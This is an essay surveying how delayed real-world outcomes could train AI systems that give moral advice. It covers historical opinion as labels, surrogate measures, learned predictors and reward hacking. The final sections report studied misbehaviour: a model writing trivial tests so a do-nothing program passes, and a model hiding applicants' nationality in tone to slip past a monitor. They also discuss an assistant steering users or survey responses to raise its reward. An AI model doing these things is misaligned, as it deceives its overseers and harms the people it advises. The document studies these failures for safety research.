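*Moral Experiments*, a draft paper by Popper and Hänni (2023), describes a smaller kind of test. Your friend Alice asks how she looks in an unflattering dress. You normally lie in these situations, but this time you tell her the truth. She is a little hurt, thanks you and changes, exactly as you predicted. You have learned nothing new about Alice, yet telling her the truth may no longer seem wrong to you.

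Your own moral reaction, such as guilt, is evidence that you did wrong only if you are more likely to feel it when you have done wrong than when you haven't, and nobody has measured whether you are. If your upbringing would make you feel guilty either way, your guilt is not evidence of wrongdoing.

Popper and Hänni think real cases can teach more than imaginary ones because people can stop thinking about an imaginary case whenever it becomes uncomfortable. They describe a 2018 experiment in which participants believed they could give one mouse an electric shock to spare five others. More chose to do so than in a hypothetical version of the dilemma. The experiment shows that real and imagined choices can differ, which matters for simulated hindsight, but it doesn't show that the real choices were better. Popper and Hänni knew of no experiment on whether people learn more from facing a real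 dilemma than from imagining one.

Mill's experiments mostly put the experimenter at risk, whereas these can harm someone else. Popper and Hänni argue that the risk is inherent. Trying an act you are already 99% sure is permissible can teach you very little about whether it is wrong, and if you aren't sure, there is a real chance that you will be doing wrong. They call this "a price in local immorality", meaning that the act may be wrong if you had nothing to learn from it.

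The price is easier to justify when the lesson will guide many later choices. In their example, someone has 10,000 days to live and tosses a coin each day to decide whether to eat meat. A correct choice is worth 100 more than an incorrect one. On day T she can take a class that will teach her which choice is correct. Since the coin is already right half the time, the value of the class is:

50 × (10,000 − T)

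(The draft has 100 in place of 50, apparently by mistake.) The class is worth 450,000 on day 1,000 but only 50,000 on day 9,000.

An assistant that advises a million people will make many more decisions than any one person, so the same reasoning would let it do much greater wrongs to its first users for the sake of later ones. Popper and Hänni answer the objection that it is wrong to sacrifice one person in this way by saying that the experimenter must either do some harm now or allow herself to do more harm later. This describes her choice fairly, but the people harmed now and the people spared later are usually different, and Alice never agreed to be part of an experiment. They also suggest the milder option of taking on new responsibilities, such as running a local club, and learning from whatever dilemmas arise.

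### What could be checked independently

Mathematicians face a similar problem with axioms, which they use to prove theorems but can't prove in the same way. In 1947 the logician Kurt Gödel suggested that mathematicians could accept a new axiom because of its verifiable consequences, even if nobody found it obvious. He meant results that they could prove without the axiom but could find or prove much more easily with it.

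Donald Martin later supplied a good example. In 1970 he used a new axiom about very large infinite sets to prove that one player always has a winning strategy in a broad class of infinite games. In 1975 he proved this for a large part of that class using only the standard axioms. The second result agreed with the first, but if it had contradicted it, the new axiom would have been discredited.

Ethics would need an equivalent of Martin's second proof. A moral principle, together with the facts, yields verdicts about particular cases, and someone would have to check those verdicts without relying on the principle. The table lists some candidates.

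| What someone could check | Is it independent of the principle? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factual predictions by the principle's supporters | Yes | The principle may survive even if the predictions fail |
| People's verdicts on particular cases | Partly; the same upbringing may have produced both | Mistakes that nearly everyone makes |
| Whether people who are free to leave an arrangement stay in it | Yes | Harm to outsiders and to those who can't leave |
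| Agreement among people who began with different views | Yes, if they didn't copy or pressure one another | Errors they had in common from the start |

Anderson gives an example of the third kind of check in a conversation with a fellow philosopher, *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014). Egalitarians have repeatedly tried to create a society of equals by living in communes, which she says always fail. This is slightly too strong, since Hutterite colonies have lasted for generations, but most people who can afford to live in smaller households prefer to. Anderson thinks egalitarians learned a lot from these failures about how people want to live, and looked for forms of equality that required less intimacy. The failures did not show that equality was a bad ideal, and the egalitarians didn't conclude that it was.

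The second and fourth checks are weaker than the number of people involved suggests, because people can share the same errors, a problem that Popper and Hänni acknowledge for moral experiments. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of c, then n judges are worth about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

People who grow up in the same society probably share many of their moral errors. If the correlation between judges' errors is just 0.1, a thousand or even a million judges provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones. To get more independent evidence, a developer would need judges who grew up very differently, and the past is the obvious place to look for them.

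### Nine centuries of text as a training signal

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned historical opinion into a set of training tasks. They were worried about *value lock-in*, in which AI systems learn the moral mistakes of their time and then reinforce them in their users. For example, an assistant trained on the approval of English merchants in 1750 would probably have told the slave trader John Newton that his work was respectable.

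The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, laws and speeches, almost all of it in English. For each of the nine centuries, they further trained a smaller and a larger version of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's texts, producing 18 models that stood in for people of the time. To measure a model's values, the researchers asked it questions from a set of 5,104, based on moral dilemmas and questionnaires, and condensed its answers into 19 numbers. They could then compare an AI's values with those of any century by calculating how similar the two sets of numbers were.

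| Task | What changes the simulated people's values | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Following | History alone | The AI's values are close to those of the current century |
| Predicting | History alone | The AI's values are close to those of later centuries |
| Co-evolving | History and the AI's own answers | The simulated people's values are close to those of later centuries |

The researchers tested two approaches. The first retrained the AI in each century on that century's preferences. The second trained it on a forecast extrapolated from past preferences. For example, if support for an answer had risen from 0.2 to 0.5 over a century, a straight-line forecast for the next century would be 0.8. They tried a simpler, first-order version of the second approach and a more complex, second-order one. The table shows results with DPO, where each century's training built on the last.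 Higher scores are better, but only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Approach | Following | Predicting | Co-evolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on current preferences | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Extrapolation didn't help with prediction, where retraining on current preferences scored slightly higher. It helped only when the AI's answers also influenced the simulated people. With RLHF, however, second-order extrapolation had the best scores for following and predicting, as long as training restarted from the original model each century. But neither version could complete the co-evolving task, because training destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues described all these results as exploratory.

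The simulated people were also unconvincing. Llama 3 had learned from modern text before it saw anything from the 13th century, and further training doesn't reliably erase what a model has learned. The researchers themselves found that their models had only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. A newer model trained only on old texts might do better, but the scoring would still be a problem. The prediction score for an AI at a given time was:

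score = sum over centuries m of (highest similarity to century m or any later century)

An AI that perfectly matches the 21st century gets full marks for all nine terms in the sum, while one that perfectly matches only the 13th century gets full marks for just one. The highest-scoring AI in the 13th century would therefore be one with 21st-century values. Qiu and colleagues assumed that whichever direction history took was progress, and this is the bridge premise in their labels. They called their approach value-neutral because they did not assume in advance what that direction would be. If slavery had returned in the 21st century, an AI would have scored higher by anticipating its return.

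### When later opinion is worse

Opinion has sometimes moved backwards. After the American Civil War, black men in the South voted and held office. By 1900, Southern states were taking the vote away from them and segregating public life, with the support of most white Southerners. A developer who used white Southern newspapers from 1900 to label the opinions of 1870 would have taught a model that equal rights had been a mistake.

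Those newspapers also illustrate how archives, including books and legal records, overrepresent people with power. Most enslaved people had no chance to publish anything, and few medieval peasants could write. The winners of a conflict also usually have more to say about it afterwards than the losers. A policy trained on such records may learn which views prevailed but not whether those views were justified.

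Later moral opinion is hard to defend by pointing to its successes. People often cite abolition as evidence that moral opinion has improved, but they count it as an improvement because they already hold the modern view of slavery. A 16th-century persecutor of heretics could have argued in the same way that opinion had been improving until it reached his own. Anderson recognises this problem when she asks in the interview whether we can find signs of progress in how beliefs changed "without just begging the question in favor of our current beliefs".

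There are also few major moral changes to learn from. Suppose there were five, all independent and all clearly for the better. If each had only a 55% chance of being an improvement, there would still be a 5% chance that all five were (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). So even a perfect record would barely rule out a process not much better than a coin toss. The real changes were also not independent. Anderson notes that American feminism grew out of abolitionism and that later campaigns borrowed the British abolitionists' methods.

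Abolition may have been partly an accident. The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that a lasting movement to ban slavery started only once in history. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several such movements to have started independently. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown attributes the timing of the British campaign to the American Revolution and its aftermath. Abolition was right regardless, but if a different war could have left later opinion in favour of slavery, agreement with later opinion is an unreliable measure of what is right.

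A later opinion can be correct and still be the wrong label for old advice. Suppose an advice column in 1950 told readers not to reveal a husband's affair to his wife, and most readers today would disagree. Some of the disagreement may be about honesty. But a wife in 1950 might have had no income and little chance of a fair divorce, so the news could have done her more harm than it would now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey held that even the best-confirmed value judgments are provisional, because the consequences of acting on them change with circumstances. Today's readers would have to judge the old advice by the circumstances of 1950 to label it fairly.

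### Counting only some changes

A developer could respond to these objections by examining how an opinion changed before using it as a label. They could count only changes that followed better information, or only those in which the people affected had a say. The table applies both conditions to four changes.

| Change in opinion or law | Did it follow better information? | Did the people affected have a say? |
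|---|---|---|
| Abolition in the British colonies | Partly; much of the evidence about free labour came afterwards | Partly; they resisted slavery and later contested the terms of free labour |
| Segregation in the American South | No | No; states were taking the vote away from black citizens |
| Same-sex marriage in the United States | Yes; evidence went against the predicted harms | Yes |
| Forced sterilisation in the early 20th-century United States | Supporters believed so | No |

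The last row shows why information alone is not enough. Many educated Americans thought modern science supported sterilising people they considered unfit, and the Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1927. A developer at the time could easily have concluded that the change in opinion followed better information. Asking whether the people being sterilised had a say would have revealed the problem, even without any advance in genetics.

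These conditions still require a moral assumption. Giving people a say in how others treat them assumes that their interests and testimony count. This assumption is more modest than "later is better" or "our present values are correct", and people who disagree about much else can accept it. It also explains, without relying on dates, why segregation was a step backwards. But not everyone would accept it, since slaveholders would have rejected it in the cases that mattered most.

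The second condition also excludes those who can't take part, such as animals harmed by cruelty and future generations harmed by pollution. If a developer discarded every change made without the participation of those affected, a policy would learn nothing from improvements in how people treat animals. If the developer let human advocates speak for these groups, someone would have to decide which advocates to trust. Anderson warns that social movements are not progressive by nature, so an advocate's sincerity and success are not enough to justify that trust.

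Because history offers so few suitable changes, it may be more useful for testing a training method than for supplying its rewards. A developer could train a model only on texts written before 1750, including whatever testimony survives from enslaved people, and then ask it about the slave trade. If the model repeated the majority opinion of the time, the method would have failed to overcome a moral blind spot that we now recognise. If the model objected, the developer would have to rule out a leak from later texts before crediting the method, as with the models that forecast news. One success would not show that the method could find the blind spots we still have.

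## What the delay costs and how it can be shortened

Waiting to see how advice turns out slows training, gives the developer fewer chances to correct mistakes, and makes it harder to tell which action caused a result. By the time a label arrives, a newer model may be giving different advice, and people go on following bad advice in the meantime. Developers can shorten the wait by using cases that have already ended, early signs of a later result, or a model that predicts results. All three have worked outside ethics, but they replace some real outcomes with assumptions, and a developer would have few ways to check those assumptions for moral advice.

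### Fewer corrections and more people exposed

A long delay limits how often a developer can change an assistant's advice and see whether the change helped. Five years allows about 60 such rounds if labels take a month to arrive, but only five if they take a year. If each round removed a tenth of the remaining mistakes, a one-month delay would leave 0.2% of the original mistakes after five years, and a one-year delay would leave 59%. The delay doesn't have to reduce the number of labels, though. If 1,000 people a week ask the assistant about a friend's affair and report back after a year, the developer receives 1,000 labels a week from the second year on.

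While the outcomes are still unknown, people act on the assistant's mistakes. Suppose a new version gives advice that ends badly for an extra 2% of users, and the harm takes a year to appear. If 52,000 people receive the advice before the first reports arrive, it will harm about 1,040 more of them than the old version would have.

The developer could try the new version on 150 people first. That would harm only about three of them, but some friendships end badly whatever anyone advises, so three extra cases among 150 would be hard to notice. Everyone else would also have to wait a year for a version that might be better.

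### When delay adds to the loss and when it multiplies it

Computer scientists study a simplified version of this problem called online learning, in which an algorithm makes one decision after another and learns from the results as they arrive. They measure its losses as *regret*, which has nothing to do with how anyone feels:

regret = total reward from the best single option − total reward the algorithm received

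*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that the effect of delay on regret depends on whether the odds stay the same. Let T be the number of decisions, and let d be the number of results still outstanding when the algorithm makes its next decision.

If each result is an independent draw from fixed odds, a late result is as informative as an early one. The delay then costs only what the algorithm loses on poor decisions while it waits:

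regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over options i of Δ_i × G_i

Here Δ_i is how much worse option i is than the best option on average, and G_i is the expected peak number of results still pending for option i, which can't exceed d. Suppose telling the friend is better than keeping quiet by 0.2 on average, and an assistant handles one such case a day. A one-year delay then adds at most 0.2 × 365 = 73 to the regret, however long the assistant runs.

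The penalty can be much larger if the odds may change in any way from one decision to the next. Researchers call this the adversarial case, although nobody has to be acting with hostile intent. The method that Joulani and colleagues analyse runs d + 1 copies of the algorithm and has them take turns, so each copy has seen the result of its last decision before it makes another. The drawback is that each copy learns only from its own decisions:

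regret with delay ≤ (d + 1) × f(T / (d + 1))

The function f is the limit on regret without delay, and for many problems it grows in proportion to √T. In those cases, the delay multiplies the limit by √(d + 1). With one decision a day and a one-year delay, that factor is √366, or about 19. Over 10,000 days, each of the 366 copies would make only about 27 decisions.

Both formulas give upper limits, so actual losses may be smaller. The only proof Joulani and colleagues could cite that the multiplication is unavoidable covers problems in which the algorithm eventually learns how every option would have done, but the woman learns about only one.

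Having more users doesn't remove the effect of the delay, because d counts decisions and not days. More users give the assistant more results to learn from, but it also advises more people before it has learned anything. With 1,000 cases a week, a one-year delay leaves 52,000 results outstanding, and the most the delay can add under fixed odds rises from 73 to 10,400.

Advice about affairs probably falls between the two cases, because people's reactions to betrayal change slowly. But the additive result assumes that good and bad outcomes take equally long to arrive, and with advice they often don't. Suppose 1,000 women tell their friends. In 400 cases there is a row within a month, and in the other 600 the friend becomes grateful only after about a year. A developer who trains on whatever has arrived after six months will see 400 failures and no successes. Waiting a full year before using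 any of the reports would correct this, but it would mean ignoring early warnings.

### Old labels and newer models

AI models also change while a developer waits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks their *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the time horizon on METR's mostly software-related tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the increase over a year is:

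2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

When a model's advice is labeled a year later, the newest models can handle tasks about ten times as long as that model could.

The trend itself seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed it, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% error would put the yearly increase between about 8 and 13 times. Estimates of any one model's horizon were much less certain.

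A tenfold increase is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. Skill at software may also be a poor guide to skill at moral advice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments, and that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. A year's progress in moral advice could therefore be much less than tenfold.

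An old label can still be useful, because it describes an answer and not only the model that gave it. If the new model would also advise the woman to tell her friend soon and in private, last year's result is relevant to both. Engineers can adjust for the change of model by giving each label a weight:

weight = P(answer from the new model) / P(answer from the old model)

If the old model advised telling the friend at once in 50% of cases and the new one does so in 5%, each label for that answer gets a tenth of its original weight. But if the new model suggests something the old one never did, such as speaking to the partner first, there are no labels to weight. Late labels are therefore most useful for correcting the old model's mistakes, which the new model may no longer make, and least useful for finding new ones.

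The world may change too. A friend who can ask his own AI whether to forgive the woman may react differently from one who couldn't.

### Finding the cause and acting on it

When the results arrive, someone has to work out which action caused them. Bansal and colleagues' simulated produce wholesaler, SMB Bench, is a relatively easy test of this skill because the business keeps full records and a single profit figure measures performance in each 90-day quarter. Across 859 quarters run by 16 models, only three models made more on average than a fixed buying rule that based its orders on recent sales and earned $6,412 a quarter. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, while a scripted expert with the same information made $10,795.

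Part of the difficulty was that customers reacted late. In some quarters, the business could lose two-thirds of a customer's orders after three weeks of deliveries that were 10% short. The model could prevent this by turning on a safeguard that bought the missing goods locally, at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

Nine of the models ran the 323 quarters with customers of this kind. The model wrote that falling orders were linked to earlier shortfalls in only the 69 quarters mentioned earlier (21.4%). In 3.7% of the 323 quarters, it also extended protection to all six customers within three mornings of writing this down. Grok 4.7 made the link in 26 quarters but did not extend protection that quickly in any of them.

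The 3.7% figure makes the models look worse than they were, because a model that protected its customers from the start had little to diagnose or fix. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had protection on 93.5% of its customers' products by day 14. But models also failed to act on their written diagnoses elsewhere. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. When the researchers replayed some of the shortages with the orders that the models' notes had called for, the value of the business at the end of the quarter rose by between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales.

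In one quarter, Gemini 4 Argon found the cause quickly because it had protected two customers on day 2 and left four unprotected, which let it compare the two groups. By day 10, the four unprotected customers had roughly halved their orders and the other two had not, so it protected the four that morning. This kind of comparison requires several similar cases, so a woman with one friend can't make it.

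Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on this problem. They restored a saved quarter to a morning between day 60 and day 85 and had the model finish it four times. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the original run and 0 if it didn't. They then tested the trained and untrained versions, with the same instructions, on a business not used in training.

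| Over 12 quarters at the new business | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Withdrawals of customer protection per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters that lost more than $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training hardly changed what the model recognised, but it made the model protect customers more consistently. It is uncertain whether this helped the business. The average improvement of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. The trained model also had two fewer disastrous quarters out of 12, but that could be luck. Consistent protection was expensive because the trained model spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency local purchases, mostly when it could have ordered the goods from wholesalers on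 credit.

This training also avoided much of the delay. Every attempt started on day 60 or later, so no action was more than 30 days from its reward. Attempts that restarted from the same morning also shared the same history. Restarting requires a simulation, because nobody can send the woman back to the same evening four times in real life.

### Cases that have already ended

A developer can avoid waiting by using cases whose outcomes are already known. Turtel and colleagues trained models to forecast news events this way, using events that resolved within weeks. To stop the model from remembering the answers, they used only events that resolved after its knowledge cutoff and discarded articles without a clear publication date.

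This safeguard brings back the delay when outcomes are slow. The question and the answer must both date from after the model's knowledge ends, so if an outcome takes a year, that knowledge will be at least a year old by the time the answer is known. The developer can train this older model or risk using a newer one whose data already includes how some of the cases ended.

Private cases carry less of this risk, because the events of the woman's year are unlikely to be in any training data. But her account can still reveal the outcome. If she writes it after the friendship has ended, she may mention her friend's temper because it turned out to matter. A model could then learn to predict outcomes from the details people choose to include. To prevent this, the developer would need her original conversation, a later report from her, and her permission to use both.

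Cases that have already ended also tend to be those that ended quickly. Suppose half of the friendships that will fail do so within a month and the rest in the third year, when a secret comes out. A dataset collected after one year would include the quick failures but count the slow ones as successes, which would make advice to keep the secret look better than it is.

For a moral question, a developer could use old cases to train a model to predict what happened, but would still have to supply the standard for judging those outcomes.

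Past outcomes are evidence, but they become a less independent test each time a developer uses them to choose between methods. Suppose 20 training methods are all right 60% of the time, and a developer tests them on the same 500 old cases. If their errors were unrelated, the best method would score about 64% by luck. The developer could expose this by waiting for new cases and testing on those. Turtel and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their training procedure in advance and testing on later events.

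### Early signs of a later outcome

A *surrogate* is an early measurement used to predict an outcome that won't be known until much later. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang showed how to combine several surrogates into one prediction. They applied the method to a job-training programme in California, where employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years.

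For the affair, a developer might ask whether the friends are still speaking after a month and use the answer to predict whether they will be friends in five years. Suppose an older study found that 80% of pairs who were speaking after a month were still friends five years later, compared with 30% of those who weren't. If a share s of users are speaking to their friends after a month, the prediction is:

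predicted share still friends = s × 0.8 + (1 − s) × 0.3

This works only if the advice affects the five-year outcome entirely through the early measure. Once the developer knows whether the two people are speaking after a month, knowing which advice the woman followed must not improve the prediction of the five-year outcome. The relationship between the one-month and five-year outcomes must also be the same for the new users as for the people in the old study.

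Keeping quiet about an affair could easily break the first condition. It protects the friendship for now but leaves a secret that may come out later. Suppose that among women who kept quiet and were on good terms after a month, only 50% are still friends after five years:

| Advice | Speaking after a month | Predicted to be friends after five years | Actually friends after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
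| Tell him | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| Keep quiet | 95% | 77.5% | 49% |

The surrogate ranks the two pieces of advice in the wrong order, and collecting more one-month reports would only make the developer more confident in the mistake.

Bansal and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments, when they rewarded a model each day for how well it restocked individual products. The daily scores rose, but profit over the 90 days fell. The scores left out effects that linked one day to the next, such as delivery fees, ageing stock and shared cash.

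Training can also make a surrogate unreliable. If the assistant earns a reward whenever two friends are speaking after a month, it could learn to tell every user to call their friend on day 29. More pairs would be speaking, but the call would do little for the friendship, and the 80% figure from the old study would no longer apply.

A surrogate for a moral outcome would have to reflect everything that matters morally, including any deception the friend never discovers. The developer would also need a long-term moral outcome to test the surrogate against. Athey and her colleagues could check their predictions against nine years of employment records, but there is no equivalent record of who was morally right.

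The loss of independent evidence is easy to overlook because the number of labels keeps growing. If the 80% figure came from 200 pairs of friends, its standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, and a million new one-month reports won't reduce it because they only provide evidence about the first month. Any error in the 80% figure shifts every prediction in the same direction.

### Predicting outcomes from past results

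A more flexible approach is to have a language model predict the outcome from records of similar cases. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, using machine-learning experiments, which are slow and expensive to run. They collected 2,653 experiments that had used about 172,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, gave a language model some of the results, and asked it to predict how other proposed changes would turn out.

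The records raised the average score across five research settings from 0.51 to 0.77. The score measures how well the predicted ranking of the changes matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In one setting, having the model reason as hard as possible raised its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest reasoning effort raised it to 0.89. If moral advice works similarly, a predictor can't make up for a lack of real cases by reasoning longer about imaginary ones.

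Records from other settings also helped, but less, raising the average score from 0.63 to 0.73. They can also mislead. A simple method that copied the results of the most similar experiments predicted that one change would improve a model, because it usually had elsewhere. The change made this model worse because the model already used a version of the same technique. Advice based on such records has the same problem when someone's circumstances differ in a way the records don't show.

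The records also need to include failures. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a predictor for machine-learning programs whose training data includes failed runs. The paper explains that a predictor trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where it is needed most. For moral advice, this means including people whose lives went badly after they followed it, some of whom will not want to speak to the developer again.

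Using a predictor as a reward is riskier than using it to make a single choice. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to other language models. They estimated that testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical training run would take 1,152,000 hours of computing and cost more than $16 million, so they used a predictor to supply the rewards. The predictor started with records of 100 real experiments.

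When they never updated those records, the predictor's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% early in training to 37% by the end, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The policy had moved towards proposals that the predictor overrated. In one group of tasks, the predictor predicted a gain from a change that actually did harm, and the share of proposals containing that change grew from 30% to 79%.

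Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by periodically testing some of the proposals the predictor currently rated highest and adding the real results to its records. With these tests, accuracy was still 61% at the end of training, and the share of proposals with the harmful change fell to 8%. When the researchers tested randomly chosen proposals instead of top-rated ones, the trained model's average improvement on one type of language model was about a third smaller.

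A developer training an AI to give moral advice would find this remedy hard to copy. The researchers paused their main experiment three times to run real tests. If outcomes took a year to appear, those pauses alone would last three years. The developer would also have to give real people the advice that the predictor rated highest, knowing that some of it was probably overrated. Bad advice about an affair can end a friendship, which is a more serious harm than the computing time wasted by a failed experiment.

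The predictor would also need a single score to predict. Lin and colleagues used a measure of how well each altered language model predicted text. For the affair, the developer would have to build a moral standard into the score, and accurate predictions would not show whether that standard was right.

As with surrogates, predicted rewards provide much less evidence than the same number of real outcomes would. In the second half of training, the predictor scored more than 14,000 proposals with only 69 new real results, about one for every 200 rewards. Further predictions only repeat the predictor's mistakes, which real outcomes can expose.

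A developer could train mostly on predictions and check them against some slow outcomes. About 300 pairs of answers with known results would be enough to distinguish a predictor that is right 61% of the time from a coin toss. But the predictor with fixed records went from useful to harmful within a single training run, and if the check takes a year, the assistant would have been giving the resulting advice for a year before the developer found out.

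## What an AI learns to do when its reward comes later

Real outcomes can expose a predictive model's errors, but an assistant that gives advice can also change those outcomes. If its reward depends on what a developer measures a year later, it can earn more by giving better advice or by influencing the measurement. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed the opposite approach, in which an overseer rewards each action for how well she expects it to turn out and never uses the real outcome. In small experiments, this prevented several kinds of cheating. But the model still learns the overseer's mistakes, and it can still mislead her within a single answer. Researchers have begun to test compromises, but the results so far provide little evidence about moral advice.

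### Forecasting an event and influencing it

Turtel and colleagues trained a model to forecast the news. Nothing the model wrote could affect the news, so it could raise its reward only by forecasting better. The reward also depended on evidence that did not exist when the model made its forecast, whereas a judge who rereads the same articles may miss the same things the model missed.

Suppose instead that an assistant forecasts whether the friend and his partner will separate while it is also advising the woman. If the chance is 50% whatever it tells her, its best possible average log score is −0.69. But if one suggestion would raise the chance to 90%, it can make the suggestion, forecast 90% and average −0.33. A suggestion that lowered the chance to 10% would allow the same score. When the assistant can affect the event, the log score also rewards making the event easier to predict, whether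 or not anyone is better off.

An adviser is supposed to affect events, so a developer can't solve this by forbidding influence. Suppose the assistant earns a reward if the two are still friends after a year and the woman says she is glad of the advice. It could earn the reward by helping her break the news kindly, or by telling her to keep the secret until the year is up. It could also skew the record, for example by reminding only satisfied users to answer the survey. Or it could influence the woman herself, who might judge the advice by values she picked up from a year of talking to the assistant.

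Nobody has to program such tactics, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. A model is *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would not have wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and coordinated cyberattacks. More capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, although the evidence is mixed on whether they cheat more often.

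### Revising the reward as news comes in

A developer who doesn't want to wait a year could reward a model immediately with a best guess and keep revising the reward as more information comes in. This idea came up in the discussion of Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which imagines a company training a powerful model, Alex, on many kinds of tasks with human feedback. One participant argued that developers would naturally calculate each reward as late as they could, because this would make Alex better at long-range planning. Revising the rewards afterward would let them do this without slowing down training.

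For the affair, the developer might start with a reward of 0.6, lower it to −0.5 after a terrible row in the first month, and raise it to 0.3 when the friends make up within the year. The corrections are −1.1 and +0.8, so the total is:

0.6 − 1.1 + 0.8 = 0.3

If the model learned equally from each correction, it would learn the same thing as if the developer had waited a year and given a reward of 0.3. (In practice, the model will have changed by the time the later corrections arrive, so they would fit it less well.) Revising the reward therefore saves time, but the model still gains from influencing anything that happens before the last correction.

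Another participant had expected a company in a race to prefer quick training, which would make Alex more short-sighted than the people running the company. After reading the argument for revision, this participant worried that Alex might typically come to care about outcomes months away, which seemed fairly close to what would make it very dangerous. A model that cared about such outcomes would have a reason to acquire influence now and use it later.

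This worry rests on argument rather than experiment. Rewarding a model for results months away makes it more likely to act in ways that produce those results, but doesn't determine what it values. In the same discussion, someone pointed out that a model might come to value not hurting people instead of the reward, and so have no reason to tamper with its rewards. A model that learned only good planning habits might not care about the distant future at all. Testing this would require training similar models, some with early rewards and others with late ones, then giving both groups a chance to sacrifice something now for influence later.

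### Replacing outcomes with an overseer's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping later outcomes out of the reward altogether. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. "Myopic" means that training credits an action only with the reward for that action, and "non-myopic approval" means that an overseer looks ahead when she sets this reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training tries to maximise:

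reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval:

reward now + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She can ask the model to explain itself or spend weeks on research, but she mustn't check what the action led to. Training then works like this:

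1. The policy carries out a whole task, such as a series of conversations with the woman.
2. The overseer scores each action for how useful it seems for what comes next.
3. The developer cuts the task into single actions and adds each approval score to any immediate reward.
4. An ordinary learning algorithm trains the policy on these separate pieces, so a reward on Friday never strengthens an action on Monday.

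Farquhar and colleagues prove what this changes using a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A model has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards that action. With ordinary training, such paths run through every later state of the world to every later reward. With MONA, later rewards don't count towards the present action, so those paths create no incentive. The paths to the immediate reward and the approval remain, so the model still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action.

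The proof is about what training rewards and doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. A model might have picked up long-term goals elsewhere, or it might find a harmful plan in which every step happens to look good.

### Three experiments on cheating

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on tasks in which cheating took more than one step. In the two tasks with language models, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could also reinforce the first step.

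In a coding task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness, and the program earned a reward for passing them. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was cheating heavily. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA models earned less training reward than the ordinary ones but did better on tests that the researchers had kept back.

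The reason it wrote good tests is less clear. In episode 43 of the AXRP podcast, Filan (2025) objected to David Lindner, one of the researchers, that an easy test can be entirely correct and so should earn full reward under MONA too. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, but the trained model may have written good ones because they scored slightly higher.

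The second task involved invented loan applications. Gemini summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Each correct decision earned 1 and each incorrect one −1. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore earn at most:

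0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The model with ordinary training scored almost perfectly, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged its summaries. The model had learned to convey nationality through their tone instead. One teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the model wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and when it described her as English, the model wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply lowered this model's score, but not that of the MONA model, which scored about 0.4. The researchers ran each method five times.

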